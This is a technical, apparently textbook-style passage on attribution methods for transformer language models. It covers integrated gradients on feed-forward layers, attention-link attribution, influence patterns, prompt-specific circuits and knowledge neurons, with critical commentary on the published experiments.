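| Sum | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The separate activations add up to 2.20, far more than the neuron's actual 0.84. The IG shares add up to 0.84, as completeness requires. The learned constants need a share too, so Kobayashi and colleagues treat them as one more part, which belongs to no token and doesn't appear on the map.

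In the closed form, the factor $g(s)/s$ is the same for every token within one neuron, so the neuron never changes the proportions between them. With GELU the factor is $\Phi(s)$, which is close to 1 for a strongly active neuron and close to 0 for an inactive one. A token gains from the FF layer if its parts are large in active neurons whose output rows in $W_2$ are long, and if its contributions through different neurons don't cancel.

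This treatment gives almost no credit to a token that switches a neuron off. Suppose one token contributes 3 to the neuron's input and another contributes −6. The sum is −3 and the activation is about −0.004, so IG gives the tokens 0.004 and −0.008. Yet without the second token the activation would be 3.00. The Shapley value gives 1.50 and −1.50, because it averages each token's effect with and without the other. IG misses the suppression because the straight path from 0 to −3 never passes through a point where the neuron is active.

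Kobayashi and colleagues compared IG with Shapley values on ten sentences of at most 15 tokens in BERT-tiny, the smallest BERT. Both methods showed similar amounts of change in the map at each step of the layer. This is reassuring about the overall averages in that model, but the test was too small to rule out large differences for particular tokens or neurons. They chose IG because it was faster. At 15 tokens, the Shapley calculations took more than 15 minutes and IG took less than a second.

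### Is DecompX an approximation?

*DecompX* is the only earlier method that Kobayashi and colleagues count as a competitor, because it also includes the FF activation. They describe its treatment as a "coarse linear approximation" and their own as free of approximation. But Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, replace the activation function with a straight line through the origin whose slope is the function's output divided by its input. That slope is $g(s)/s$, exactly what IG from a zero baseline gives. Given the same parts, the two methods therefore split the activation identically. (RelP, a method for finding circuits, has a rule for the SiLU activation that gives the same slope.)

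Both descriptions are partly right. The line approximates the activation function poorly at most inputs, but it passes through the one point the sum depends on. The total is therefore exact, so "without approximation" is accurate for it, but how that total is divided among tokens still depends on the choice of IG and a zero baseline.

Modarressi and colleagues divide the learned constants among the tokens instead of leaving them as a separate part. Each token gets a share of a constant vector $b$ in proportion to $|b \cdot v_j|$, where $v_j$ is the token's part of the vector to which the model adds $b$. This makes the token scores add up to the full output, but the rule is a convention, which they support with preliminary results.

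A contribution map for layer 10 refers to the vectors that enter layer 10, and by then the vector at "Tokyo" may contain much information from other positions. GlobEnc and ALTI trace contributions back to the original tokens by multiplying the maps of successive layers, a procedure called rollout. If the vector at "of" gets 60% of its content from the position of "capital" in layer 2, and that position got 50% of its content from "Tokyo" in layer 1, this route contributes 30%. The calculation assumes that layer 2 draws evenly on the content at "capital", but it may use only the half that didn't come from "Tokyo". The later method DecompX avoids this assumption by carrying each token's vector separately through every layer to the final class logits.

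Modarressi and colleagues tested the methods by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The table shows the average fall for BERT-base on four classification datasets:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the FF layer added | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
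| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| IG on input tokens | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The comparison with IG is not quite fair because it used a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps, and combined IG's scores for each token by taking their norm. This loses the sign, which DecompX keeps.

The two GlobEnc rows are more informative here because they differ only in whether they include the FF layer, with the same slope as in the 2023 maps. Adding this layer helps slightly on all four datasets. This is the best available evidence that FF contributions of this kind are related to what a model predicts.

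### Gated layers

Newer models such as Llama 3.1 have gated FF layers, and the closed form no longer applies to them. In a SwiGLU layer, each neuron multiplies two sums:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(s)\cdot t, \qquad s = \sum_j p_j, \qquad t = \sum_j q_j.$$

Token $j$ contributes $p_j$ to the gate and $q_j$ to the value that the gate multiplies. SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU among the functions that their decomposition covers, but their formula takes a function of a single sum. IG itself can still be applied. Moving both sums from zero along a straight path gives

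$$\mathrm{IG}_j = p_j\,t\,\frac{g(s) - G}{s} + q_j\,G, \qquad G = \int_0^1 g(\alpha s)\,d\alpha,$$

where $g$ is SiLU. These shares add up to $g(s)\,t$, as they should, but the tokens no longer have a common factor.

Suppose token A supplies the whole gate sum, $s = 1$, and token B supplies the whole of $t = 1$. The neuron's output is about 0.73, and IG gives 0.40 to A and 0.33 to B. Treating the gate as a fixed coefficient, as norm-based analysis treats attention weights, would instead give all 0.73 to B and nothing to A. Both divisions add up to the full output, so anyone who applies the method to Llama has to decide whether a token that opens a gate should get credit. None of the models in the 2023 experiments has a gated layer, so the results don't help with this decision.

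### What the feed-forward layers change

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed eleven masked language models (six sizes of BERT, three retrained copies of BERT-base and two RoBERTa models) and two small decoders, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and OPT (125 million). The texts were the 992 Wikipedia passages from the 2020 paper and 872 film review sentences from SST-2.

To measure how much a step changes the map, Kobayashi et al. compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between the map's entries before and after the step, and report $1 - \rho$. A score of 0 means that the step left the order of the contributions unchanged. The average score across layers was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2 for the FF layer, and 0.27 and 0.38 for layer normalisation. The FF layers with large effects were the 3rd and the 9th to 11th in BERT-base, but mostly early ones in GPT-2.

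The two models' scores may not be comparable. In GPT-2, the causal mask sets every contribution from a later token to zero, both before and after the FF layer. If the calculation includes these zeros, which fill nearly half of the map, they raise the correlation and make the change look smaller than it would in BERT.

Kobayashi and colleagues then looked for the token pairs whose contributions the FF layer amplifies most. They rescaled each column of the two maps to add up to 1, subtracted the earlier map from the later one, and averaged the differences for each pair of token types. Many of the top pairs belong together:

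- *Pieces of one word.* In GPT-2's first layer, "stud" and "ies" are among the most amplified pairs.
- *Compounds and set phrases.* BERT's first layer amplifies "soap" and "opera", and GPT-2's third layer "rather" and "than".
- *Repetitions.* BERT's eleventh layer amplifies pairs of the same word at different positions, such as "tiny" and "tiny".

One author sorted the top 50 pairs in each layer into such categories, which the team had drawn up after a first look at the data. For comparison, the same person labelled 50 random pairs and 50 random neighbouring pairs, and these had a different mix of categories. Only one person labelled the pairs, so it is unclear whether someone else would have assigned the same labels. The pattern also seems weaker in GPT-2's later layers, where the top pairs include "loves" with "ashi" and "operational" with "not".

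Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the FF layers simply amplify pairs of words that often occur together. In BERT-base, the rank correlations between the amplification of each pair and a measure of its co-occurrence on Wikipedia were only 0.06 to 0.14, and they conclude that co-occurrence is not the explanation. This is convincing for token pairs in general but less so for the top 50, because a correlation over a very large number of pairs can be close to zero even if the few at the top, such as "soap" and "opera", co-occur unusually often.

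One of their examples is close to the Tokyo prompt. They gave BERT-base the sentence "Tokyo is the capital of" followed by a mask token, and found that the FF layer in the twelfth and last layer amplified the contribution of "Tokyo" at the mask. The map shows only that a larger share of the vector at the mask traces back to the position of "Tokyo" after this FF layer. That share could encode "Japan", the fact that the sentence is about Asia, or the name "Tokyo" itself, so the result doesn't establish that the FF layer looks up the country.

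### Cancellation and a few large coordinates

Much of the change that FF layers make to the map disappears once the calculation includes the residual connection and normalisation that follow. (For GPT-2, this is the normalisation at the start of the next layer.) Kobayashi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of redundancy in the transformer.

This is partly because, in most layers, the vector that bypasses the FF layer is more than twice as long as the one the FF layer adds, so the old contributions dominate the total.

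The published formula for this step seems to contain a mistake. The bypassed vector is the output of the attention block, which already contains parts from all positions, so each token's part should be added back to that token's share. The formula adds back only the part from position $i$, so the shares don't add up to the layer's output. The mistake may be in the printed formula but not in the code.

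Normalisation reduces the change further by shrinking a few coordinates. FF outputs have very large values in certain coordinates, and $\gamma$ tends to be small in those coordinates. Where FF layers changed the map a lot, the correlation between $\gamma$ and the average size of the FF output in each coordinate ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT-base and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 1% of coordinates where $\gamma$ is smallest, about 8 out of 768. The average change due to the FF layer fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

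They suspect that the large coordinates signal a possible change in the mixture, which normalisation then usually prevents. A simpler explanation is that the measurement gives these coordinates too much weight. A vector's length depends on the squares of its coordinates, so a few very large ones can decide which token appears to contribute most. If the next normalisation always shrinks them, their size before that step is a poor guide to what later layers receive. On this view, the 0.02 for GPT-2 is more accurate than the 0.15, and the FF layer has little to cancel.

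Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) had already raised this objection to lengths in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They also objected that a length ignores direction. Suppose two tokens contribute $(5, 3)$ and $(0, -3)$, which add up to $(5, 0)$. Their lengths are 5.8 and 3, so the second token seems to account for about a third of the output, although it only cancels part of what the first one added.

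Their own method, ALTI, scores a token by how close its vector $v_j$ is to the output $y$:

$$c_j \propto \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - v_j\|_1\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values without squaring them. In the example, the first token gets $5 - 3 = 2$. The second would get $5 - 8 = -3$, which the formula replaces with 0, so the first token gets all the credit.

When Ferrando and colleagues deleted the top-scoring words from SST-2 sentences, the probability that BERT gave its predicted class fell by 0.317 on average with ALTI and by 0.174 with GlobEnc, which uses lengths. The two methods also differ in how much of the layer they cover, so the gap may not be due only to how they measure contributions. ALTI can't distinguish a token that strongly opposes the output from one that contributes nothing, because it scores both 0.

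### How to read a contribution map

A contribution map treats several quantities that depend on the tokens as constants, most importantly the attention weights. If the words "capital of" cause a head to attend to "Tokyo", the map credits "Tokyo" for the vector that the head copies and gives "capital of" no credit for directing the head there. The standard deviations in the normalisation and the factors $g(s)/s$ in the FF layer are also fixed at their actual values. With all of these fixed, the layer is a sum of matrix products, which is why it can be divided exactly. Replacing a token could change all of them, so the map should not be used to predict the result of activation patching.

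Lengths also hide cancellation. In the GELU example, the absolute values of the three shares add up to 3.36, while the neuron's activation is 0.84. Similarly, the vectors from two tokens can be long and nearly opposite, so both stand out on the map even though their sum is close to zero. IG's completeness holds for the vectors but not for their lengths.

The maps also don't measure effects on any prediction. A large contribution from "Tokyo" to the vector at "of" may affect the logit of "Japan" or the logit of a comma, or the model may not use it at all. DecompX improves on this by extending the decomposition to the logits, although its tests covered only BERT-style classifiers. Kobayashi and colleagues don't test their maps with ablations or patching.

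The method is therefore most useful for describing where a layer's output comes from and for suggesting hypotheses about FF layers that combine words into phrases. Its running time grows quickly with text length and model size, and Kobayashi and colleagues expect it to require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. The closed form removes the numerical integration, but every pair of positions still needs its own vector. In GPT-2 XL, a 100-token prompt would need 5,050 vectors of 6,400 numbers in each layer.

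### LIG: letting the attention weights change

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies IG to whole parts of the layer instead of only the activation function. The attention weights change as the input vectors move along the integration path, so a token can get credit for its effect on those weights as well as for the content it supplies.

IG needs a single number as its target, but an attention head produces a vector at each position. Suzuki and colleagues use the distance that this vector has moved from its baseline value. If $o_j(\alpha)$ is the head's output at position $j$ at point $\alpha$ on the path, the target is

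$$\|o_j(\alpha) - o_j(0)\|.$$

Kobayashi et al. add up the IG scores over the coordinates of each input vector and divide by the total, so that the input tokens' shares add up to 1. They split the layer's final vector at position $j$ among the heads in the same way. This second calculation includes the residual connection, both normalisations and the FF layer.

Multiplying the two sets of shares gives the contribution of token $i$ through each head. If token $i$ supplies 40% of a head's output and that head supplies 20% of the layer's, token $i$ contributes 8% of the layer's output through that head. Adding these products over all heads gives the token's total contribution. One can also apply IG to the whole layer at once, and ideally the two results would agree. Suzuki and colleagues test this by measuring the distance between the two lists of shares. For example, moving a share of 0.15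 from one token to another produces a distance of about 0.21.

They ran the test on BERT-base with 1,700 sentences of news text, and the result depended strongly on the baseline. With the zero vector as the baseline for the whole layer, the smallest average distance was 0.769. The other main option sets every input vector to that of the output token, so the path measures what the other tokens add by differing from it. With this baseline for the whole layer and for attention, the distance was 0.214. For the FF side, choosing between zero and the attention output at the start of the path changed the distances by about 0.001 at most.

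Suzuki and colleagues warn against ranking whole-layer distances across baselines, because each baseline changes the reference scores as well as the scale. The more than threefold gap therefore doesn't show that the second baseline is better by that factor. The residual connection probably explains much of the gap. With a zero baseline, the whole-layer scores credit a token for the part of its own vector that the residual connection carries forward. The scores computed through the heads omit this credit, because Suzuki and colleagues hold the vector carried by the residual connection constant when they divide the output among the heads. The 2021 mixing ratios suggest that the omitted part is large.

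If the baseline is the output token's own vector, the bypassed vector doesn't change along the path, so the residual connection gets no credit in either calculation. The output token itself also scores exactly 0 in both, since its vector is the same at the baseline and the input. Some of the agreement between the two calculations therefore comes from the choice of baseline. The zero score is also a problem for measuring how much of a token's old vector survives the layer. Suzuki and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the missing score, one based on the scores from a zero baseline and the other on the attention weights, but they don't settle whether either is right.

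In one example sentence, LIG contributions came mainly from nearby words in the first layers, from related but distant words in the middle layers, and from the whole sentence in the last layers. Suzuki and colleagues present this pattern as a qualitative impression. Their composition test compares one set of IG scores with another, so it can expose inconsistencies in the method but can't show that either set matches the effect of changing a token.

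## Attributing predictions to attention weights, and attention weights to their causes

Suppose that, on the Tokyo prompt, a head at the last position, "of", puts a weight of 0.70 on "Tokyo". We could ask whether this attention link affected the prediction "Japan", or why the head attended to "Tokyo" and not to "capital". IG needs a different set-up for each question. To find out whether the link mattered, we treat the attention weights as the variables and the prediction as the target. To find out why the head attended to "Tokyo", we treat the attention weight as the target and the earlier activations that determine it as the variables. We cannot answer either question with contribution maps that treat attention weights as fixed.

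### Self-Attention Attribution

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, treat the attention weights of one layer as if they were the model's input. The score of the link from position $i$ to position $j$ in head $h$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}^h_{ij} = A^h_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A^h_{ij}}\,d\alpha,$$

where $A$ contains the weights of all heads in the layer and $F$ is the target, such as the probability of a class. At $\alpha = 0$ no token attends to any other, and at $\alpha = 1$ the layer works normally. Hao and colleagues use 20 steps.

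By completeness, the scores in a layer add up to the change in the target when the layer's attention weights are scaled from zero to their actual values. Multiplying a head's weights by $\alpha$ also multiplies its output by $\alpha$, so the head's total score equals the score IG over activations would give its output, with a zero baseline and all heads in the layer scaled together. Unlike IG over activations, the method also divides that total among the head's individual attention links.

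In one example, the separator token had large attention weights but small attribution scores. This fits the finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that the token's transformed vectors are short, because the gradient with respect to an attention weight depends on the vector that the weight multiplies.

Hao and colleagues tested the scores on BERT-base, trained for four classification tasks, by removing heads from every layer in order of score. Removing the top two heads per layer made accuracy collapse, while keeping only those two gave nearly 97%, higher than the full model's accuracy on any class they list (at most 93%). This is probably because they computed the scores for the correct label, which favoured heads that push the model towards the right answer. The 97% is therefore poor evidence that the other ten heads per layer are unnecessary.

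Their second pruning test ranked the heads once per dataset, using 200 held-out examples. With a tenth of the heads left, accuracy was about 60% on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence entails another. An older ranking, which multiplies each weight by the slope of the training loss, gave about 40%, and guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. The older ranking resembles a one-step version of IG, but it also combines the link scores differently, so the gap may not be due to IG's averaging of gradients.

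To show how information moves through the layers, Hao and colleagues build an attribution tree:

1. Add up each link's scores over the heads of a layer.
2. Below the last layer, drop links that score less than 40% of the highest score in their layer.
3. Start from the token whose links to other tokens have the largest total over all layers.
4. Go down layer by layer, adding links from tokens already in the tree to new ones.
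5. Connect the tokens in the tree to the special start token, whose final vector the classifier reads.

For one pair of sentences that BERT classified as entailment, the tree joined "supplement" in one sentence to "add something extra" in the other. This connection makes sense, but each layer's scores are calculated separately, so a tree can join a strong link in layer 5 to a strong link in layer 6 even if the second link doesn't pass on the information from the first.

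Hao and colleagues also used the scores to attack the model. They searched 3,000 examples for the links with the highest scores and inserted the linked words into other texts, at the same relative positions. The table shows some of the results:

| True label | Inserted words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, entailment | with, math | 82.87% | 0.80% |
| MNLI, neutral | floods, Iowa, ice, Florida | 82.00% | 34.77% |
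| MNLI, contradiction | also, sometimes, S | 84.94% | 34.17% |
| SST-2, negative | remove, -fies | 91.82% | 72.20% |

BERT is clearly sensitive to these words, but the drops may exaggerate its mistakes. A sentence with "math" added may no longer follow from the other sentence, so "entailment" may no longer be the right answer. The altered texts are also compared only with unaltered ones. Inserting random words in the same places would show how much the choice of words matters.

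### Rows that no longer sum to 1

Halfway along the path, the weights in each row of the attention matrix add up to 0.5, which softmax can't produce. In the real model, a head can attend less to "Tokyo" only by attending more to something else.

Suppose a head has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two positions, and each position adds 5 to the target per unit of weight. Scaling the weights from a baseline of zero gives scores of 3.5 and 1.5, which measure what the head's output contributes. A baseline with equal weights of 0.5 measures what the head's choice of positions contributes. Every row on the path from this baseline adds up to 1, and the scores are 1 and −1. They sum to 0 because the target is 5 however the head divides its attention, so attending to the first position rather than the second made no difference.

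*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition of faithfulness that generalises the objection. Under this definition, attribution scores must predict the effects of a set of interventions, and training must have prepared the model for the altered states that define the scores. BERT's usual training does not prepare it for attention rows that add up to 0.1, so scores from the scaled path would probably fail the second condition. The same objection would apply to zero ablation of whole heads.

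There is some evidence that unrealistic points on the path can distort IG in language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) examines the path from zero embeddings to a prompt and finds that gradients are large near zero, where the inputs are unlike real text, so this part of the path dominates the scores. The problem may be milder for attention weights, because scaling them leaves the existing vector in the residual stream, so normalisation doesn't have to enlarge a near-zero vector.

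### Influence Patterns

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, score whole routes from an input word to the output, which avoids the problem of joining links from separate calculations. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to a word is a sum over all routes, and each route contributes the product of the slopes along it. A pattern $\pi$ is a list of nodes, and its influence covers every route that passes through all of them:

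$$I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_z \prod_i \frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)}.$$

The average is over points $z$ on the straight line from a baseline of mask tokens to the actual sentence. Unlike IG, this definition doesn't multiply by the change in the input, so the influences don't add up to the change in the target.

Lu and colleagues search greedily because even the coarser of their two graphs has at least a million routes. They start with all routes from one word to the output and choose, layer by layer, the position that keeps the influence highest. Between each pair of chosen positions, they then pick either one attention head or the residual connection. The search may miss the best route, and the single route it finds can't represent information that spreads over several positions.

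The grammar tasks used a six-layer BERT and 1,000 sentences for each type of construction. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" when another noun came between subject and verb, or choose the right reflexive pronoun, such as "himself". For sentiment, Lu and colleagues used BERT-base and 220 short film reviews.

Residual connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the detailed patterns. In example sentences, the subject's influence stayed at its own position until the last layer, where one head carried it to the masked verb. Kobayashi and colleagues, who did not use gradients, found low mixing ratios, which also suggest that much of the information bypasses attention.

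Some patterns suggested that BERT relied on the wrong cues. When the subject was singular, the word "that" followed the same route as the subject, as if BERT processed it as a singular pronoun rather than the start of a clause. Lu and colleagues say that such observations need more quantitative support.

To test the patterns, they kept only the nodes in the patterns of words that favoured the correct answer, and set all others to zero. The table gives the accuracy that remained, with the same number of nodes kept in the three middle rows:

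| Nodes kept | Verb agreement | Reflexives, number | Reflexives, gender | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.96–1.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Patterns, positions only | 0.96–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Highest conductance | 0.88–0.93 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Highest attention weights | 0.49–0.63 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Patterns with heads and residual connections | 0.56–0.70 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

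The reduced model beats the full one on reflexives and sentiment, probably because the selection again favoured the correct answer. The gap between patterns and attention weights is more informative. Replacing the residual connections in the detailed patterns with all the heads in the same place lowered accuracy to between 0.48 and 0.58, about chance.

In the grammar tasks, however, the head in the pattern had the largest attention weight of any head on that link in 46% to 59% of cases, against 12.5% by chance. Attention weights and influence differ partly because the slope through a head covers both the content that the head copies and the effect of the input on the attention weights. We therefore can't tell from a high influence alone whether a word supplied information or directed a head's attention.

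### Attention weights and ablations in newer models

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested attention weights on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They blocked attention to random sets of tokens in all heads and layers, and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. The average attention weight over all heads predicted these changes poorly, especially in Phi-3.5-Mini.

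A weighted sum with one learned coefficient per head did much better, and performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each prompt. Learning the coefficients takes the equivalent of about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Attention weights can therefore predict which tokens matter if we know which heads to rely on. The ablations never cut individual links, so this result applies only to tokens. The gradient method that did worse used only the size of the gradient at the actual input, so the comparison isn't evidence against IG.

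### From attention scores to attention weights

It is easier to explain why a head attended somewhere before the softmax, because the attention score is a dot product of a query and a key. If we write the vectors behind the query and key as sums of parts, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of parts. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The parts are features, which are directions in the activations that a separately trained network picks out.

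One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The attention scores of the relevant heads came partly from a feature at "Sally" for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed this feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among features, and measures how much of each score the features leave unexplained.

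But a high score doesn't guarantee a high weight, because the positions compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition, and that they have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use IG for this step. Their method, ACC++, starts from one head at one position and the position $s$ that it attends to. It splits the vector used to compute the query into the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and FF layers. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that the head's query and key matrices respond to, and treats each component's output along each direction as a candidate. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, this gives about 7,500 candidates. The method splits the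 keys in a similar way.

Let $c_{kj}$ be the contribution of candidate $k$ to the score of position $j$. For each position, the contributions add up to the score before the softmax, $a_j = \sum_k c_{kj}$. The IG path raises all scores from zero to their actual values, and $p(\alpha) = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha a)$ gives the attention weights along the way. The credit of candidate $k$ for the weight on $s$ is

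$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \int_0^1 p_s(\alpha)\Big(c_{ks} - \sum_j c_{kj}\,p_j(\alpha)\Big)\,d\alpha.$$

The sum inside the brackets is the competition term. It subtracts the candidate's average contribution to all positions, weighted by the attention they receive. In this invented example, a head can attend only to "Tokyo" or "capital":

| Candidate | Adds to score of "Tokyo" | Adds to score of "capital" | IG credit for weight on "Tokyo" |
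|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0.19 |
| Sum | 3 | 1 | 0.38 |

Candidate A contributes most to the score of "Tokyo", but gets no credit because it raises the score of "capital" by the same amount. Candidate C doesn't affect the score of "Tokyo", yet gets as much credit as B because it lowers the score of "capital". The credits add up to 0.38, the difference between the actual weight of 0.88 and the weight of 0.5 that "Tokyo" would have if both scores were zero. Every row on this path adds up to 1, so the objection to scaled attention weights doesn't apply.

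With two positions, the credits are proportional to the difference between the two contributions, and a single gradient would rank the candidates in the same order. Averaging gradients along the path can change the order when there are more positions, because they all count equally at the start and the strongest count most at the end.

Franco and colleagues then remove the highest-ranked candidates one at a time, recomputing the softmax, until the weight on $s$ falls below a threshold. On the main task the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of available positions, so with 15 positions it is about 0.17. The removed candidates are the explanation. To build a circuit, they start from the components that directly affect the answer's logit, explain where the heads among them attend, and repeat the process for the earlier heads they find. Edge scoring across the whole model instead measures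 effects on the final output.

### Different circuits for different prompts

In Franco and colleagues' main task, a sentence names two people and stops just before saying which of them receives an object. If John is giving Mary a bottle, the correct next word is "Mary". The circuits their method finds in GPT-2 small average 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for the earlier version in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). The new version changed both the candidates and the treatment of the softmax, so the reduction can't be credited to IG alone.

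Because the method gives a circuit for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could group prompts by how similar their circuits were. The groups matched the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M. One GPT-2 head that copies the answer was active with both name orders but received different signals in each. When the recipient's name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that an automatic procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the signals were more general cues about sentence structure. Averaging over both kinds of prompt could hide this difference.

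They also compared English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits (a correlation of 0.88 with genetic distance), but this is based on only six pairs of languages.

The descriptions are less reliable than the circuits because a language model wrote and judged them. In a statistical test of whether a description fitted a signal's strongest examples better than random ones, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The circuits are also incomplete, because the method doesn't trace what caused an FF layer to write a signal. It explains where heads attend, but not where the content they copy came from.

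### What a high score on an attention link means

Suppose Self-Attention Attribution gives the link from "of" to "Tokyo" a high score, with the logit of "Japan" as the target. This means that the link accounts for a large share of the logit's rise as the layer's attention is scaled from zero to its actual strength. It doesn't establish that the head copied the country, because the head may have copied only the identity "Tokyo", with a later FF layer looking up "Japan". The vector at "Tokyo" may also contain information from earlier tokens.

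The score also doesn't predict what would happen if we cut the link. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they held the attention of the other heads fixed. They suspect that later heads otherwise start attending to the name when earlier ones stop. A link can therefore contribute to the prediction on a prompt even if cutting it changes little. To measure the effect of cutting it, we have to block the link before the softmax, so that the remaining weights rise to sum to 1, and rerun the later layers.

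A high credit from ACC++ supports a different claim, that a candidate helped to raise one attention weight above an equal share. That weight may still have no effect on the answer, for example if the head copies a very short vector. To claim that an earlier component helped to produce "Japan" by directing a head to "Tokyo", we need evidence that the component raised the attention weight and that the weight raised the logit for "Japan". The most direct test is to remove the component's signal from only that head's query or keys and check that both the weight and the logit fall.

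## Locating facts in feed-forward neurons

On the Tokyo prompt, an attention head can carry information from "Tokyo" to the last position, but some part of the model has to supply the fact that Tokyo is in Japan. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used IG to look for the neurons in BERT's FF layers that supply such facts. They concluded that a handful of "knowledge neurons" express each fact, and that changing these neurons can change the fact the model expresses. Other researchers have since used similar procedures to look for neurons associated with grammar, truthfulness and social bias.

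### The argument for knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues start from an idea that Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in 2020, that an FF layer works like a memory. For example, a neuron could respond to questions about the capital of Ireland, and its row of $W_2$ could favour "Dublin". The argument has four premises:

1. A model expresses a fact when it fills in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___".
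2. IG from a baseline of zero activation finds the neurons that deserve credit for the answer.
3. Neurons that get credit on many paraphrases of the prompt belong to the fact and not to the wording.
4. If changing these neurons changes the answer, they are responsible for the fact.

Let $\bar w_i^{(l)}$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and let $P_x(\hat w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when that neuron has the value $\hat w$. The score is

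$$\mathrm{Attr}\big(w_i^{(l)}\big) = \bar w_i^{(l)}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x\big(\alpha\,\bar w_i^{(l)}\big)}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\,d\alpha,$$

which Dai and colleagues approximate with 20 steps. They score only the neurons at the mask token, where BERT predicts the answer. They then select neurons as follows:

1. Take several prompts for the same fact. Their dataset has 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with 8.63 prompt templates per relation on average.
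2. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep the neurons that pass this test on more than 70% of the prompts.
4. For each relation, raise or lower the 70% threshold in steps of five points until the facts have between two and five neurons on average.

This leaves an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in BERT-base. The last step guarantees that the average is small, so this is not a finding about BERT.

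For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same selection with each neuron's activation as its score:

| | Chosen by IG | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons that two facts with the same relation share | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons that two facts with different relations share | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability with the neurons at 0 | −29.03% | −1.47% |
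| Change in the answer's probability with the neurons doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The percentages are relative, so an average suppression would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43.

The neurons also responded to text from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 when the text contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 when it contained only the subject, with a random word masked. The two cases differ in the masked word as well as in the content of the text, because BERT has to predict a city name in one and an arbitrary word in the other. A few examples are more convincing. In one, "Dublin" was masked in two sentences, and the neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on the sentence that described Dublin as the capital of Ireland and −0.30 on the one that described it only as a famed city there.

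To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the $W_2$ rows of its neurons by subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times the embedding of a new one. The old answer stopped being the top prediction in 48.5% of cases, and the new one replaced it in 34.4%. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons gave 4.7% and 0.0%.

They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the rows of 20 neurons to zero. The perplexity of the correct answers, which is higher when the model gives them lower probability, rose by between 37% and 141% for the erased relation and by between 1% and 10% for the others. But for places of birth, the perplexity was already 1,450 before the change. The model typically gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 1,450, so it had little knowledge of these facts to erase.

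### What the score measures

As written, the formula changes one neuron at a time, so it gives the same result as zeroing that neuron. The code almost certainly doesn't do this, because it would be too slow. Dai and colleagues report that processing a fact with nine prompts takes 13.3 seconds. Changing every neuron separately would require about 6.6 million gradient computations, or half a million per second, while changing all the neurons in a layer together would require 2,160. The scores therefore probably come from applying IG to the activations of one layer at a time.

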